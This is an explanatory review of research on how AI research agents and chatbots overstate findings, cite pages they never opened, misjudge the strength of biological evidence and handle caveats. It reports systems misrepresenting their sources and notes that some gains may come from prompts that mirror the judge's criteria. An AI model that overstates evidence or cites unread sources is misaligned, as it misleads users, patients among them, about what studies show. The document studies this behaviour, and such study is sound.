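Singha Roy and colleagues describe three recurring errors. In **unsupported composition**, an agent combines separate findings into a conclusion that no source tested. One report argued that three methods for speeding up AI models would together keep a very large model fast, although they had only been tested separately. An agent would make the same error with the mouse compound if it combined "reduces inflammation in cells" with "inflammation accompanies memory loss in patients" and concluded that the compound protects patients' memory.

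In **scope expansion**, an agent drops the conditions under which researchers obtained a result. For example, it might turn a result in one strain of mice into a claim about Alzheimer's disease. In **premature closure**, an agent uses final-sounding language, such as "definitively proves," when the question is still open. One report stated that a training method "fundamentally resolves" a problem, but according to the report's sources, the method only reduces it.

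### How far to trust the scores

Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. The judge model, GPT-5, gave the same score as the first researcher 56% of the time and a score within one point 93% of the time. The two researchers matched each other about as often, at 58% and 96%. But the first researcher agreed on only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 rated as materially overstated, so the percentages in the table are approximate.

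The judge's scores also differed more between systems than the person's did. In this sample, the person's average scores were 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini, while the judge's were 1.71 and 3.04. Both ranked Luna first, DR Tulu second and Gemini last, as did two other judge models, from Google and Anthropic. This makes it less likely that GPT-5 simply favored another OpenAI model. But the sample didn't include the Claude systems, so the evidence for the gap between them and the GPT-5.6 systems comes only from GPT-5's scores.

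SmoothScore checks a report only against the documents it cites. If an agent cited the mouse paper and missed a failed replication, the conclusion could still score a perfect 1. The judge's instructions also exclude outside knowledge, such as the low success rate of Alzheimer's drugs. A good score means a report matches its sources, and the sources for an early finding may be a small and unusually favorable sample of the evidence.

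The questions weren't mainly biomedical either, and covered subjects such as AI training, computer memory and mathematics, where a qualifier like "in mice" rarely applies. The scores are good evidence that recent agents overstate conclusions, but they don't measure how often agents overstate preclinical findings.

### Citing pages without opening them

On the AI research questions, Luna opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%), and Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). About two thirds of each system's reports cited no page that the system had opened. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph. Singha Roy and colleagues couldn't see how much text Sonnet 5 received in its search results, because Anthropic's tool encrypts them, so the 2% counts only full pages.

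An agent that relies on excerpts or abstracts may miss qualifications that appear elsewhere in a paper. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used a language model to rate how strongly the main result was stated in different sections of thousands of articles. Claims were weakest in the discussion in all six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, including one on healthcare, where they were strongest in the abstract. Thelwall used one model and articles from one publisher, and did not check the ratings against human judgments, though he argues that the model's interpretation is what matters if a model will be passing the claim on.

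Abstracts may also be losing some of their caution. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) found that hedging in machine-learning papers declined by 23% after the release of ChatGPT, and they suspect that AI writing tools are the cause. If biomedical writing changed in the same way, even a faithful summary would sound more confident than it would have before.

To test whether reading the sources helps, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 answer 61 of the questions again. In some runs, the models received the full text of the documents they had originally cited, with web search turned off. In some, they received extra instructions to state the conditions behind each result, point out disagreements between sources, avoid merging separate findings into a stronger claim, and use conclusive language only when the sources clearly justified it. The table shows the share of conclusions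 that were materially overstated.

| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Using both the instructions and the documents more than halved the rate in each model. For Luna, the instructions alone lowered it by about 4 percentage points and the documents alone by 6, but together they lowered it by 17. For Sonnet 5, the corresponding reductions were 17, 10 and 36 points. This makes sense because a model can't state the conditions behind a result if it was never given them, and a model that has them may still leave them out unless it is prompted to include them.

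The improved reports usually kept the main point but stated it differently. In one web-search report, Luna concluded that one AI paper's method appeared stronger than another's across broad tests. When it had the full papers, Luna reported the same higher scores but added that the two teams had measured performance differently, so the scores didn't prove that one method was better. An agent comparing two compounds tested in mice at different laboratories would need to make the same kind of correction.

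Part of the gain may come from telling the models what the judge would look for, since the instructions closely match the scoring criteria. The reports with both changes were also 30% to 40% longer, which might matter to a patient who wants a short answer. Even with both changes, Sonnet 5 materially overstated a quarter of its conclusions.

These instructions worked much better than Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy. One likely reason is that "state the setting in which a result was shown" tells a model what to do, unlike "do not introduce any inaccuracies". But the two studies used different models, tasks and measures, and nobody has tested the two kinds of wording against each other.

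Reading every document in full is expensive. Singha Roy and colleagues also tried giving each model the supporting and opposing evidence that SmoothScore had collected and asking it to revise its own draft. On an expert-written scoring guide for overall report quality, Luna's drafts gained 4.4 points over their original 68.3, and Sonnet 5's gained 12.0 over 64.4. Revising with the full documents raised the scores by 4.1 and 9.7 points, and revising with no new material raised them by about 1 point or less. The collected evidence was only a tenth to a fifth as long as the documents. The test measured overall quality, not overstatement, but it suggests that an agent could search its sources specifically for limitations before finishing an answer. A model would still have to read the documents first to collect the evidence.

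### Chatbots and misleading health questions

People often ask a chatbot about a treatment without giving it a paper. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes how researchers tested five chatbots in February 2025. Each chatbot answered 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The researchers called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead someone without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

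HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that 49.6% of the chatbots' answers were problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic. The chatbots did worst on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They answered confidently and gave few caveats.

The researchers wrote the questions to push chatbots toward misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the problem. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, the audit tested ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022, and the newest of the other models dated from December 2024. The audit appeared in April 2026, so news stories about it described models that were well out of date.

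A small test of newer chatbots had better results. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers 44 answers about a wrist injury. Eight answers, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, contained something inaccurate or misleading. Coders found no such errors in the answers from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and no answer met the test's criterion for potentially harmful advice. The wrist questions were not designed to mislead, so the two studies can't show how much chatbots have improved.

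### Lost qualifiers, unread sources and leading questions

The evidence that models drop qualifiers while writing is strong, because it comes from experiments in which the model had the whole source. The reason is less clear. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training is partly responsible. Developers often train models on human ratings, and if raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers, models may learn to produce them. That would fit the results, but Peters and Chin-Yee didn't compare models before and after such training.

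The test with full documents showed that failing to read sources also contributes to overstatement, but this can't explain the differences between systems. QUEST opened 74% of the pages it cited, far more than any other system whose browsing the team could observe, yet it materially overstated 55% of its conclusions. Developers therefore can't judge an agent's accuracy only by how often it opens its sources. QUEST may overstate conclusions because it never receives the page itself. A second model reads the page and passes on extracts chosen to suit QUEST's stated goal, so limitations outside that goal may be left out.

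The evidence on question framing is weaker. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising, or asked for an overview of a whole topic. Asking which approach is more promising implies that one of them is, and the agent may drop qualifications to justify its choice. In the audit of five chatbots, 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers were responses to open-ended questions. But those questions also differed from the closed ones in content, since they often requested lists, while the closed ones often had a single correct answer. Neither team isolated the effect of framing by asking the same question in a neutral and a leading form. If framing does matter, "Will this compound help my mother?" is a risky question, because it invites a verdict that the mouse paper can't support.

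### Whether models drop the species

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how often language models omit the species when they describe a preclinical finding. The rates above can't substitute for one, because Peters and Chin-Yee's coding can miss an omitted species and the abstracts in the spin experiment were all about trials in people.

SmoothScore could in principle catch the error, but its instructions may make that harder. Its two evidence-gathering agents are supposed to skip statements that only describe an experiment's setting, and to mention the setting in a note if it matters. "The study used 20 mice" would probably not count as evidence by itself, and the judge has to base its decision on the quoted evidence rather than the notes. The mice might therefore affect the decision only if a quoted result mentioned them. Anyone using SmoothScore on biomedical reports should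 change the instruction about experimental settings.

Singha Roy and colleagues cite earlier research in which models summarizing medical evidence left out details such as the subtype of a disease. Models could plausibly leave out the species too, although "in mice" is more noticeable and developers may have trained newer models to keep it.

The closest published example is a demonstration in *GroundWork* (2026), which presents a tool for examining the evidence behind an argument. A researcher checks whether a redesigned cancer immunotherapy improves outcomes in patients, and sixteen pieces of evidence seem to support the claim. When the tool colors them by source, she sees that twelve come from four preclinical studies, and that the only one from a clinical trial explains the reasoning behind the drug's design and reports no outcome. The drug had failed in a trial. She keeps the animal results,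 marks them as questionable for patients, and narrows the claim to animal models. The demonstration doesn't measure how often an AI system would make the mistake she avoided, but it illustrates how a treatment that failed in people can seem well supported if nobody tracks which species each piece of evidence comes from.

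## Whether language models can judge how strong biological evidence is

To tell the user how likely the compound is to help, an assistant has to judge how strong the evidence in the mouse paper is. A summary can keep all of the paper's qualifiers without doing this. Researchers have tested whether language models can make such judgments by asking them to estimate probabilities, grade evidence and predict the results of new experiments. Models can often tell which claims are more likely to be true, but the confidence they state is frequently wrong.

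### Scoring a probability

The **Brier score** measures how far stated probabilities were from what happened. An outcome counts as 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Suppose an assistant gives the mouse result an 80% chance of recurring in a second laboratory. The forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the result recurs and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way.

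The Brier score is a **proper scoring rule**, which means that a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by stating the true probability. If 5% of compounds of a given kind become treatments, answering 5% for each of them scores 0.0475 on average. Answering 0% scores 0.05, and answering 50% scores 0.25.

A forecaster can rank claims well and still score badly. Suppose an assistant gives four findings a 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% chance of recurring, and the last two recur. The ranking is perfect, but the probabilities for those two were far too low, so the Brier score (lower is better) is 0.36, worse than answering 50% every time. Answers of 20%, 30%, 70% and 80% would have ranked the findings in the same order and scored 0.065.

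Researchers therefore measure ranking separately, often with **AUROC**, the chance that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, because anyone who knows how past forecasts turned out can use those results to rescale new ones.

### Updating by odds

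A forecaster also has to know how far to move when new evidence arrives. The standard rule uses odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose an assistant initially gives the memory compound a 5% chance of becoming a treatment, roughly the approval rate for treatments tested in animals. A small human trial then reports a benefit. If 60% of compounds that eventually succeed get such a result, compared with 15% of those that fail, the result is four times as likely for a compound that will succeed. The starting odds of success are 1 to 19, and multiplying by four gives 4 to 19, or about a 17% chance, so the compound will still probably fail.

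A second, independent result of the same strength would raise the odds to 16 to 19, or about 46%. A press release about the first trial would leave them at 4 to 19, because it adds no new data.

The same rule applies to repeated mouse experiments. A repeat with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate is 16 times more likely to succeed if the finding is true than if it is false, so a success multiplies the odds that the finding is true by 16.

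### A test with hidden experiments

In October 2026, the San Francisco company Edison Scientific released a large test of whether models weigh biological evidence in this way. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, describe the test, EDB-Bio, which has 96,000 hypotheses for training models and another 6,000 for testing them. The hypotheses come from three areas:

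- Some state that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene in a line of cancer cells.
- Some state that a line of cancer cells needs a particular gene to grow. Researchers check this by disabling the gene with the editing tool CRISPR.
- Some state that a DNA variant is associated with a higher or lower value of a trait, such as a cholesterol measurement, in large groups of people.

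For each hypothesis, the team hid one published measurement that tests it directly and gave the model up to 16 other results. Some were closely related, such as the same drug's effect on the same gene in other cells, and others were irrelevant. The team then asked the model for the probability that the hidden measurement would support the hypothesis. For 768 of the test hypotheses, the team asked before showing any evidence and again after adding each result, to measure how much each result changed the model's answer.

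One hypothesis was that belumosudil, an approved drug, lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a line of colorectal cancer cells. A model that the team had trained for the task was given seven results, including two for the same drug and gene in other cells that showed the gene becoming more active. It gave the hypothesis a 20% chance. The hidden measurement showed an increase, so the hypothesis was false and the forecast scored 0.04.

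The table shows the main results, averaged over the three areas. The calibration gap is the average distance between the stated probabilities and how often hypotheses given those probabilities proved true. The team trained the Ibis0 models, starting from the open model Qwen3.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration gap | AUROC | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 | not applicable |
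| Qwen3, before training | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.661 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, answering in text | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 | 0.171 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked hypotheses fairly well, but both scored worse than if they had answered 50% every time, which gives a score of 0.25 (lower is better). The last column shows that most of the problem was the scale of their probabilities. The team used half of the known outcomes in each area to fit a simple correction to the probabilities, then applied it to the other half. This brought both models' scores well below 0.25 and left the rankings almost unchanged. An assistant could make the same correction for a new kind of question only if someone had already collected outcomes for similar questions.

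### Why the probabilities were too low

Igoe and colleagues call the untrained models underconfident because hypotheses proved true more often than the stated probabilities implied. The term is easy to misread, since a model that gives a hypothesis a 10% chance of being true is quite confident that it is false.

Excessive hedging can't be the main reason the models scored above 0.25, because answers that are merely too close to 50% never score worse than that on average. For example, if 30% of a group of hypotheses are true and a forecaster cautiously says 40%, the average score is 0.22. A forecaster who says 10% when half the hypotheses are true averages 0.41. The models scored poorly because they too were often overly sure that hypotheses were false.

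That might have been a reasonable mistake. The team chose the hypotheses so that half would be true, but positive results are much rarer in the original data. Only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant change in gene activity, and cancer cells depend on the tested gene in 9.7% of cases. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated for a setting where 9% of hypotheses are true. In a test where half are true, the odds for every hypothesis should be about ten times higher, so an answer of 20% should become about 72%.

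Results from the three areas fit this explanation. The genetic catalog consists mostly of significant associations, so a model familiar with it has less reason to start from a low estimate. Claude Opus 5 had a calibration gap of 0.08 for genetics, compared with 0.33 for drug effects and 0.31 for gene dependency. Its Brier score for genetics was 0.20, better than always answering 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol was also best calibrated on genetics, but by a smaller margin. The areas differ in other ways too, so this pattern doesn't prove the explanation.

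Telling the models to assume a 50% starting probability improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse. Either something besides the base rate was lowering their answers, or the models couldn't apply the instruction properly. The low scores don't show that these models would be too pessimistic about a mouse compound, because a low starting probability is correct for findings that rarely hold up in people.

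### Overreacting to single results

The models also changed their probabilities too much when they saw a new result. Igoe and colleagues compared how much each result moved the models' odds with how much it should have, judging by the outcomes. They expressed this as a slope, where 1 means the changes were the right size and anything lower means they were too large.

A slope of 0.5, for example, would mean that when a model multiplied the odds by four, it should have multiplied them by two. For the memory compound, the chance should then have risen from 5% to about 10%, not 17%. Qwen3 had a slope of 0.13 before training. The version of Ibis0 that answers in text had a slope of 0.89, the only one compatible with 1. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were in between.

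Part of this apparent overreaction is noise. A model that answers in text can give slightly different probabilities when asked the same question twice, and the analysis counts some of that variation as a response to evidence. Noise can't explain all of the overreaction, though, because the Ibis0 classifier always gives the same answer to the same input and still had a slope of 0.41.

Large changes after individual results don't necessarily add up to much learning. After all 16 results, Claude Opus 5's odds had moved toward the right answer by an average factor of only about 1.4. Before training, Qwen3's odds had moved the furthest, by a factor of 2.7, but it had the worst Brier score. The order of the results mattered very little for GPT-5.6 Sol and only slightly for Claude Opus 5.

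Biologists had ranked the types of evidence by relevance, and the models didn't always follow the ranking. For drug effects, Claude Opus 5 gave too much weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects across all genes, relative to measurements of the gene in question. All the models gave less weight than the biologists did to results for drugs that work in the same way as the drug in question. The models may have been right to discount some of those results. In the belumosudil example, the test labeled the malaria drug artesunate as working the same way because the database describes both drugs as inhibitors, but they act on different targets. Igoe and colleagues accept that the disagreements could reflect errors by the models, flaws in the ranking or both.

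### What training changed and what didn't transfer

The team trained Ibis0 to answer in text by rewarding each forecast with 1 minus its Brier score. They trained the classifier, which outputs a probability directly, with another proper scoring rule. Training cut the calibration gap from 0.31 to 0.03 for text answers and to 0.07 for the classifier, and it also improved the rankings. The trained model scored slightly worse when it reasoned in writing before answering.

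Better probabilities also helped a system choose which experiment to look at next. The team used Ibis0 to calculate which result would probably reduce uncertainty most. The first choice from this calculation gave about 2.5 times as much information as the best choice by a model simply asked to pick. Asking Ibis0 to pick gave no such advantage.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 is uneven because only Ibis0 had been trained on tens of thousands of similar questions. In a stricter test of whether the skill carries over to an unfamiliar area, the team trained classifiers on two areas at a time and tested each on the third. The classifier tested on drug effects achieved 70% of the improvement in Brier score that training on all three areas would have given, compared with 46% for gene dependency and 26% for genetics.

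Training the classifier on the other two areas improved its calibration in the third, but barely improved its ability to separate true hypotheses from false ones. It may simply have learned to keep its answers centered on 50%, since half the hypotheses were true in every area. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this balance may explain the transfer. If so, the same tendency would be harmful elsewhere, because an assistant that started from 50% for every compound tested in mice would greatly overestimate how many become medicines.

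EDB-Bio comes closer to testing whether a model can predict that a finding will recur under slightly different conditions than whether it will translate to humans. It includes no mouse experiments, so it doesn't test whether a model can predict human results from mouse results. Each hidden measurement is of the same general kind as much of the evidence, such as one cell line's response to a drug when the evidence includes other cell lines' responses. The models also receive tidy numerical results and never have to find flaws in a written paper. EDB-Bio is still useful evidence about a simpler skill that any judgment about the mouse compound would require.

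### Grading a claim without seeing the study

Doctors often rely on grades of how well evidence supports a claim. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, June 2026) tested whether 22 open models could assign such grades. The models had between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, and some were specially trained in medicine or reasoning. The test used 20,611 short clinical claims graded high, moderate, low or very low.

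Tayebi Arasteh asked each model to state the grade. He also trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the claim. The classifiers had a median AUROC of 0.72. The models' stated grades were right about 22% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and were almost unrelated to the correct ones. Showing the models eight graded examples didn't help much. The 22% figure excludes six of the 22 models, which couldn't produce usable grades without examples.

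Tayebi Arasteh's own checks make it unlikely that the models represented how strong the evidence was without reporting it. A classifier that used only the words and letter patterns in each claim reached an AUROC of 0.79, better than the classifier trained on the models' activations, and adding the activations to its inputs made it worse. When he trained the activation classifier on two grading systems and tested it on a third, its performance fell to chance. The signal in the activations came largely from wording that happened to go with certain grades, and it was no clearer in larger models.

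The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of clinical trials, where a trial's grade depended on how its automated risk-of-bias score compared with those of the other trials. The models saw only a sentence about the trial's finding, which might not reveal whether the trial was blinded, and they had no information about the cutoffs between grades. The classifier, by contrast, was trained on more than 14,000 graded examples.

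Accuracy is a poor measure here too. Always answering "low" would have been right for 49% of the test claims, while the classifiers' median accuracy was 47%. Their AUROC is more informative because it shows that they could partly separate the grades.

The study covers clinical claims, so it provides little direct evidence about mouse experiments. But it gives a reason to distrust a grade that an assistant assigns after seeing only the claim. The sentence "The compound improves memory" would look the same whether it came from one experiment with 20 mice or from several large human trials.

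### When a model can answer "uncertain"

Giving a model the option to express doubt can make it doubt too much. In *CalBrief*, Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) collected 16 small sets of AI research papers and wrote 96 conclusions about them. Human checkers rated the support for 61 as moderate and for 35 as weak. Under their rules, a narrow setting alone didn't lower the rating of a conclusion that stayed within what the papers had measured.

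GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash then rated the same conclusions. When "moderate" and "weak" were the only choices, their average score was 0.53, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the checkers on both labels. When Fu and colleagues added "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence," the average fell to 0.22. Telling the models about gaps in the evidence as well made almost no difference.

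CalBrief, a more elaborate system that lists the gaps in a set of papers and then applies fixed rules to choose a label, had the worst results. It downgraded 59 of the 61 conclusions with moderate support, calling 22 weak, 16 uncertain and 21 insufficiently supported. About 63% of the drop in score from the simple two-label question to CalBrief came from the extra labels, and about 36% came from the system's rules.

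Much of the drop from the extra labels comes from the scoring. The answer key contained only "moderate" and "weak," so a model that answered "uncertain" was always marked wrong, even when the support was weak. When Fu and colleagues counted both new labels as "weak," Claude Sonnet's best score rose to 0.65, above its two-choice score of 0.56. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash came close to their two-choice scores but didn't beat them. At least for Claude Sonnet, the extra labels seem to have captured useful information about which conclusions had weak support.

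CalBrief's rules made a different mistake, which matters for preclinical findings. They treated missing evidence about a wider setting as a weakness in a claim about a narrow one. Suppose six laboratories found that a compound improved memory in one strain of mice. That would be strong evidence that the compound improves memory in this strain, but weak evidence that it will help patients. A system that gives both claims the same low grade understates the evidence for the first. But this was a small pilot with 96 conclusions, none from biology, and two people independently rated the strength of only 12.

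### Predicting new experiments

A third kind of test asks models to predict an experiment's result and say how sure they are. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions about experiments, half in biology and the rest in chemistry and physics. The team took the experiments from papers published after March 2025, to keep the results out of the models' training data, and turned off web search. Some questions were multiple choice, and others asked for a number or a written prediction.

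The 15 models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts answering questions in their own subfields got about 20% right. The models and experts differed more in how well they could tell which of their answers to trust. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and their accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. Experts were right on about 5% of the questions they considered impossible to answer without running the experiment, but on about 80% of those they considered most predictable. Since their overall accuracy was about 20%, they can't have rated many questions as most predictable.

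The models did better on the questions that experts had rated as predictable, but the models' own ratings didn't identify which questions were easier for them. Giving the models background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points and left their confidence roughly the same. Background that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered accuracy.

The newest models in this test, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are from late 2025, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date. Still, SciPredict shows that asking for a number doesn't by itself make a model cautious.

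### Overclaiming in prose, pessimism in numbers

Models often overstate findings when they summarize research, but in EDB-Bio they gave hypotheses probabilities that were too low. This difference may have more than one cause.

Part of the contrast comes from the word "underconfident." A low number means that the model doubts the hypothesis in EDB-Bio, but that it doubts its own answer in SciPredict. A model can therefore be overconfident in both tests if it is too sure that a hypothesis is false in EDB-Bio and too sure that its prediction is right in SciPredict. Igoe and colleagues released every model's forecasts, so anyone could check this by taking the side that the model considered likelier in each forecast and seeing whether, for example, answers given with 90% confidence were right 90% of the time.

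Models may also give low probabilities because they expect few hypotheses to be true. If they expect about one in ten to be true, they will look pessimistic in any test where half are true. Researchers could check this by rerunning EDB-Bio with positive results as rare as they are in the original data. If the calibration gap disappeared, the low probabilities would reflect a sensible assumption about how often hypotheses are true.

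Summarizing a reported result is also a different task from forecasting one the model hasn't seen. A model could write "the compound improves memory" because that is the paper's wording, and still give the result a low chance of recurring. To test whether summaries convey too much confidence, researchers could give a model findings with known outcomes and ask it to summarize each one and estimate the probability that it would recur. Readers who saw only the summaries would estimate the same probabilities. If their estimates were much higher than the model's, the summaries would be conveying more confidence than the model states when asked. Neither EDB-Bio nor SciPredict included summaries, so they can't answer this question.

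The form of the answer may also matter. Unlike a request for a summary, a request for a probability makes the model consider whether the claim could be false. Two findings are consistent with this. In CalBrief, models expressed more doubt once they had labels for it, and Yun and colleagues found that models were less swayed by spin when they had to look for it first. Researchers could test this by randomly varying the form of the answer while keeping the evidence and the question the same. If a model wrote more cautiously after stating a probability, the request for a number would be changing how it judged the evidence, and developers could use that.

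Training on human ratings could also make a model overclaim more in prose than in numerical forecasts. Raters may reward confident writing, as Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but they probably see far fewer numerical forecasts of gene activity. If that is the cause, the same model should overclaim more in prose after this training than before it, while its forecasts should change much less. However, Igoe and colleagues cite earlier research in which such training made models overconfident about their answers to factual questions, so its effects may not be limited to prose.

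### Optimism from a literature short of failures

Models may also overestimate how often experiments succeed because of the papers they train on. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) argues that a model trained mostly on positive results will learn to predict that experiments succeed. Lee cites an analysis of more than 4,600 papers in which the share reporting positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. In psychology, 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish before anyone knew the outcome.

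Lee presents the effect on models as a hypothesis but doesn't test it. The closest evidence he cites comes from chemistry, where adding failed reactions to a model's training data improved its predictions. The low probabilities in EDB-Bio are evidence against the simplest version of the idea, that models expect every experiment to succeed. But the hypotheses in EDB-Bio concern specific genes in specific cells, and few papers discuss any one of them. Models could still be too optimistic about treatments, which papers and press releases describe in hopeful terms.

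Lee proposes testing models on 200 to 500 completed clinical trials. The models would estimate each trial's chance of success using only what researchers knew when it began, such as the drug, the disease and the design. Lee predicts that they will overestimate the chances of the trials that failed. In a second experiment, some models would also see records of related trials. Lee predicts that records of successes alone will make the forecasts worse, and that adding failures will improve them, especially with an explanation of why each trial failed.

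The first experiment needs two safeguards. The results of older trials may be in a model's training data, so researchers should use only trials that reported results after that data ends, as SciPredict did with its experiments. They should also compare the model's average forecast with the actual success rate for trials of the same phase. High forecasts for failed trials alone don't show that a model is too optimistic, because even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes give a good chance to a trial that fails. If about a third of Phase 2 trials succeed and a model gives them an average chance of 60%, it is too optimistic, however well it ranks them.

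## How readers respond to caveats

Even if an assistant judges a mouse finding correctly, the user sees only the words of its answer. In experiments, small changes in wording affect how broad or certain a finding seems to readers. Readers often notice a caveat but don't always grasp how serious it is.

### Generic, past-tense and hedged conclusions

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees to rate 18 one-sentence research conclusions, half from psychology and half from biomedicine. Most of the people with advanced degrees were from one of these two fields. The team also asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the questions, in 50 separate chats each.

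Each conclusion had three versions, and each participant saw one of them. A generic version might be "Statins reduce the risk of heart problems." The past-tense version would use "reduced," and the hedged version would add "might" or "the study suggests that." Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely the conclusion applied (from only the people studied to all people), how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

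Averaged over all participants, including the models, past-tense conclusions scored 0.36 points lower than generic ones on how widely they applied, and hedged conclusions scored 0.30 points lower. The past tense raised credibility by 0.05 points, and hedging lowered it by 0.14. Interest in reading, sharing or using the finding fell by less than 0.1 points with either wording.

Psychologists rated the conclusions as applying less widely than laypeople did, by 0.32 points, and biomedical researchers rated them lower than laypeople by 0.49 points. Both groups of researchers also lowered their ratings more than laypeople did when a conclusion was in the past tense. A scientist who writes "improved" instead of "improves" may therefore expect readers to limit the claim to the study, while lay readers still apply it widely.

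The models, by contrast, gave higher ratings than laypeople. ChatGPT-5 rated the conclusions 0.25 points higher for how widely they applied and 1.05 points higher for credibility, and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 and 0.69 points higher. This might help explain why models write so many generic statements, but survey ratings can't show what happens when a model writes a summary.

At the end, the team asked which of four wordings would best report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect:

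| Preferred wording | Laypeople | People with advanced degrees | ChatGPT-5 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" | 55% | 48% | 48% | 56% |
| "XYZ was an effective treatment" | 11% | 14% | 0% | 40% |
| "XYZ might be an effective treatment" | 11% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| "XYZ is an effective treatment" | 6% | 3% | 52% | 4% |
| No single choice | 16% | 28% | 0% | 0% |

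The paper's headline figure is that 64% of people who expressed a preference favored "this study suggests." The share is 51% when the 87 people who expressed no preference are included.

Many respondents called the generic wording overconfident. They also disliked "might," and one wrote that a conclusion with that word "doesn't need any study at all to say that." Some worried that "was effective" could imply that a treatment no longer works. ChatGPT-5's responses often justified the generic wording as confident and easy for non-experts to use.

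Survey respondents preferred "this study suggests" even though hedged conclusions got lower credibility ratings. The ratings combined that phrase with "might," so they don't show whether "suggests" alone lowers credibility. Lower credibility may also be the right response to a single study. All 18 conclusions were about people, so the survey can't show how readers interpret "the compound improves memory" when the only evidence comes from mice.

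### Caveats in science news

*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) tested caveats that were full sentences. In the first experiment, 164 people read nine short stories adapted from press releases. A third of the stories had no caveat, a third had a general caveat that the scientists wanted more research before generalizing, and the rest added a specific reason. In a story about testosterone and empathy, for example, the reason was that the test was simple and didn't capture every part of empathy.

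Half of the participants rated how confident the researchers seemed, on a scale from 0 to 100. A general caveat lowered their ratings by 14 points (0.90 standard deviations), and a specific one lowered them by 19 points (1.18 standard deviations). The other half rated how interesting the stories were, and caveats changed those ratings by less than half a point. Real caveats from press releases lowered perceived confidence by less, 0.36 standard deviations. Interest again stayed about the same, although it differed by 10 points between appealing and unappealing topics.

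Caveats also didn't make the stories seem harder to understand. In a mock newsroom, 29 journalism students were no less likely to select press releases with caveats. Similarly, coverage didn't fall in Adams and colleagues' trial of real press releases.

In another experiment, the team took a technical detail that didn't limit the finding and introduced it with a phrase such as "One caveat to the findings." Perceived confidence fell by 6 points, but it didn't fall when the team presented the same detail as an exciting development. A technical caveat can therefore convey caution to readers who don't follow it, so a lower confidence rating doesn't prove that they understood the limitation.

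Bott and colleagues asked readers how confident the researchers seemed, but not whether they themselves believed the finding or would act on it. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) came closer to measuring belief in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*. One of their trials used ten news stories about preclinical research that contained spin, and a version of each rewritten without it. The team randomly assigned 300 members of an online patient community to read one version of one story. Readers then rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 7.5 with spin and 5.8 without, a difference of 1.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 2.3), or about two thirds of a standard deviation.

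The rewritten stories removed exaggerated language and also added cautions, so the trial can't separate the effects of these two changes. The standard caution for animal research was that it could take years to learn whether the treatment helps people, and that fewer than 1% of drugs tested in animals or cells win approval.

A caveat can lower readers' expectations and still leave them much too high. The average of 5.8 was above the scale's midpoint, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 1%, or even with the 5% that Ineichen and colleagues found. The comparison is inexact, because the scale wasn't a percentage and the question was about benefit rather than approval.

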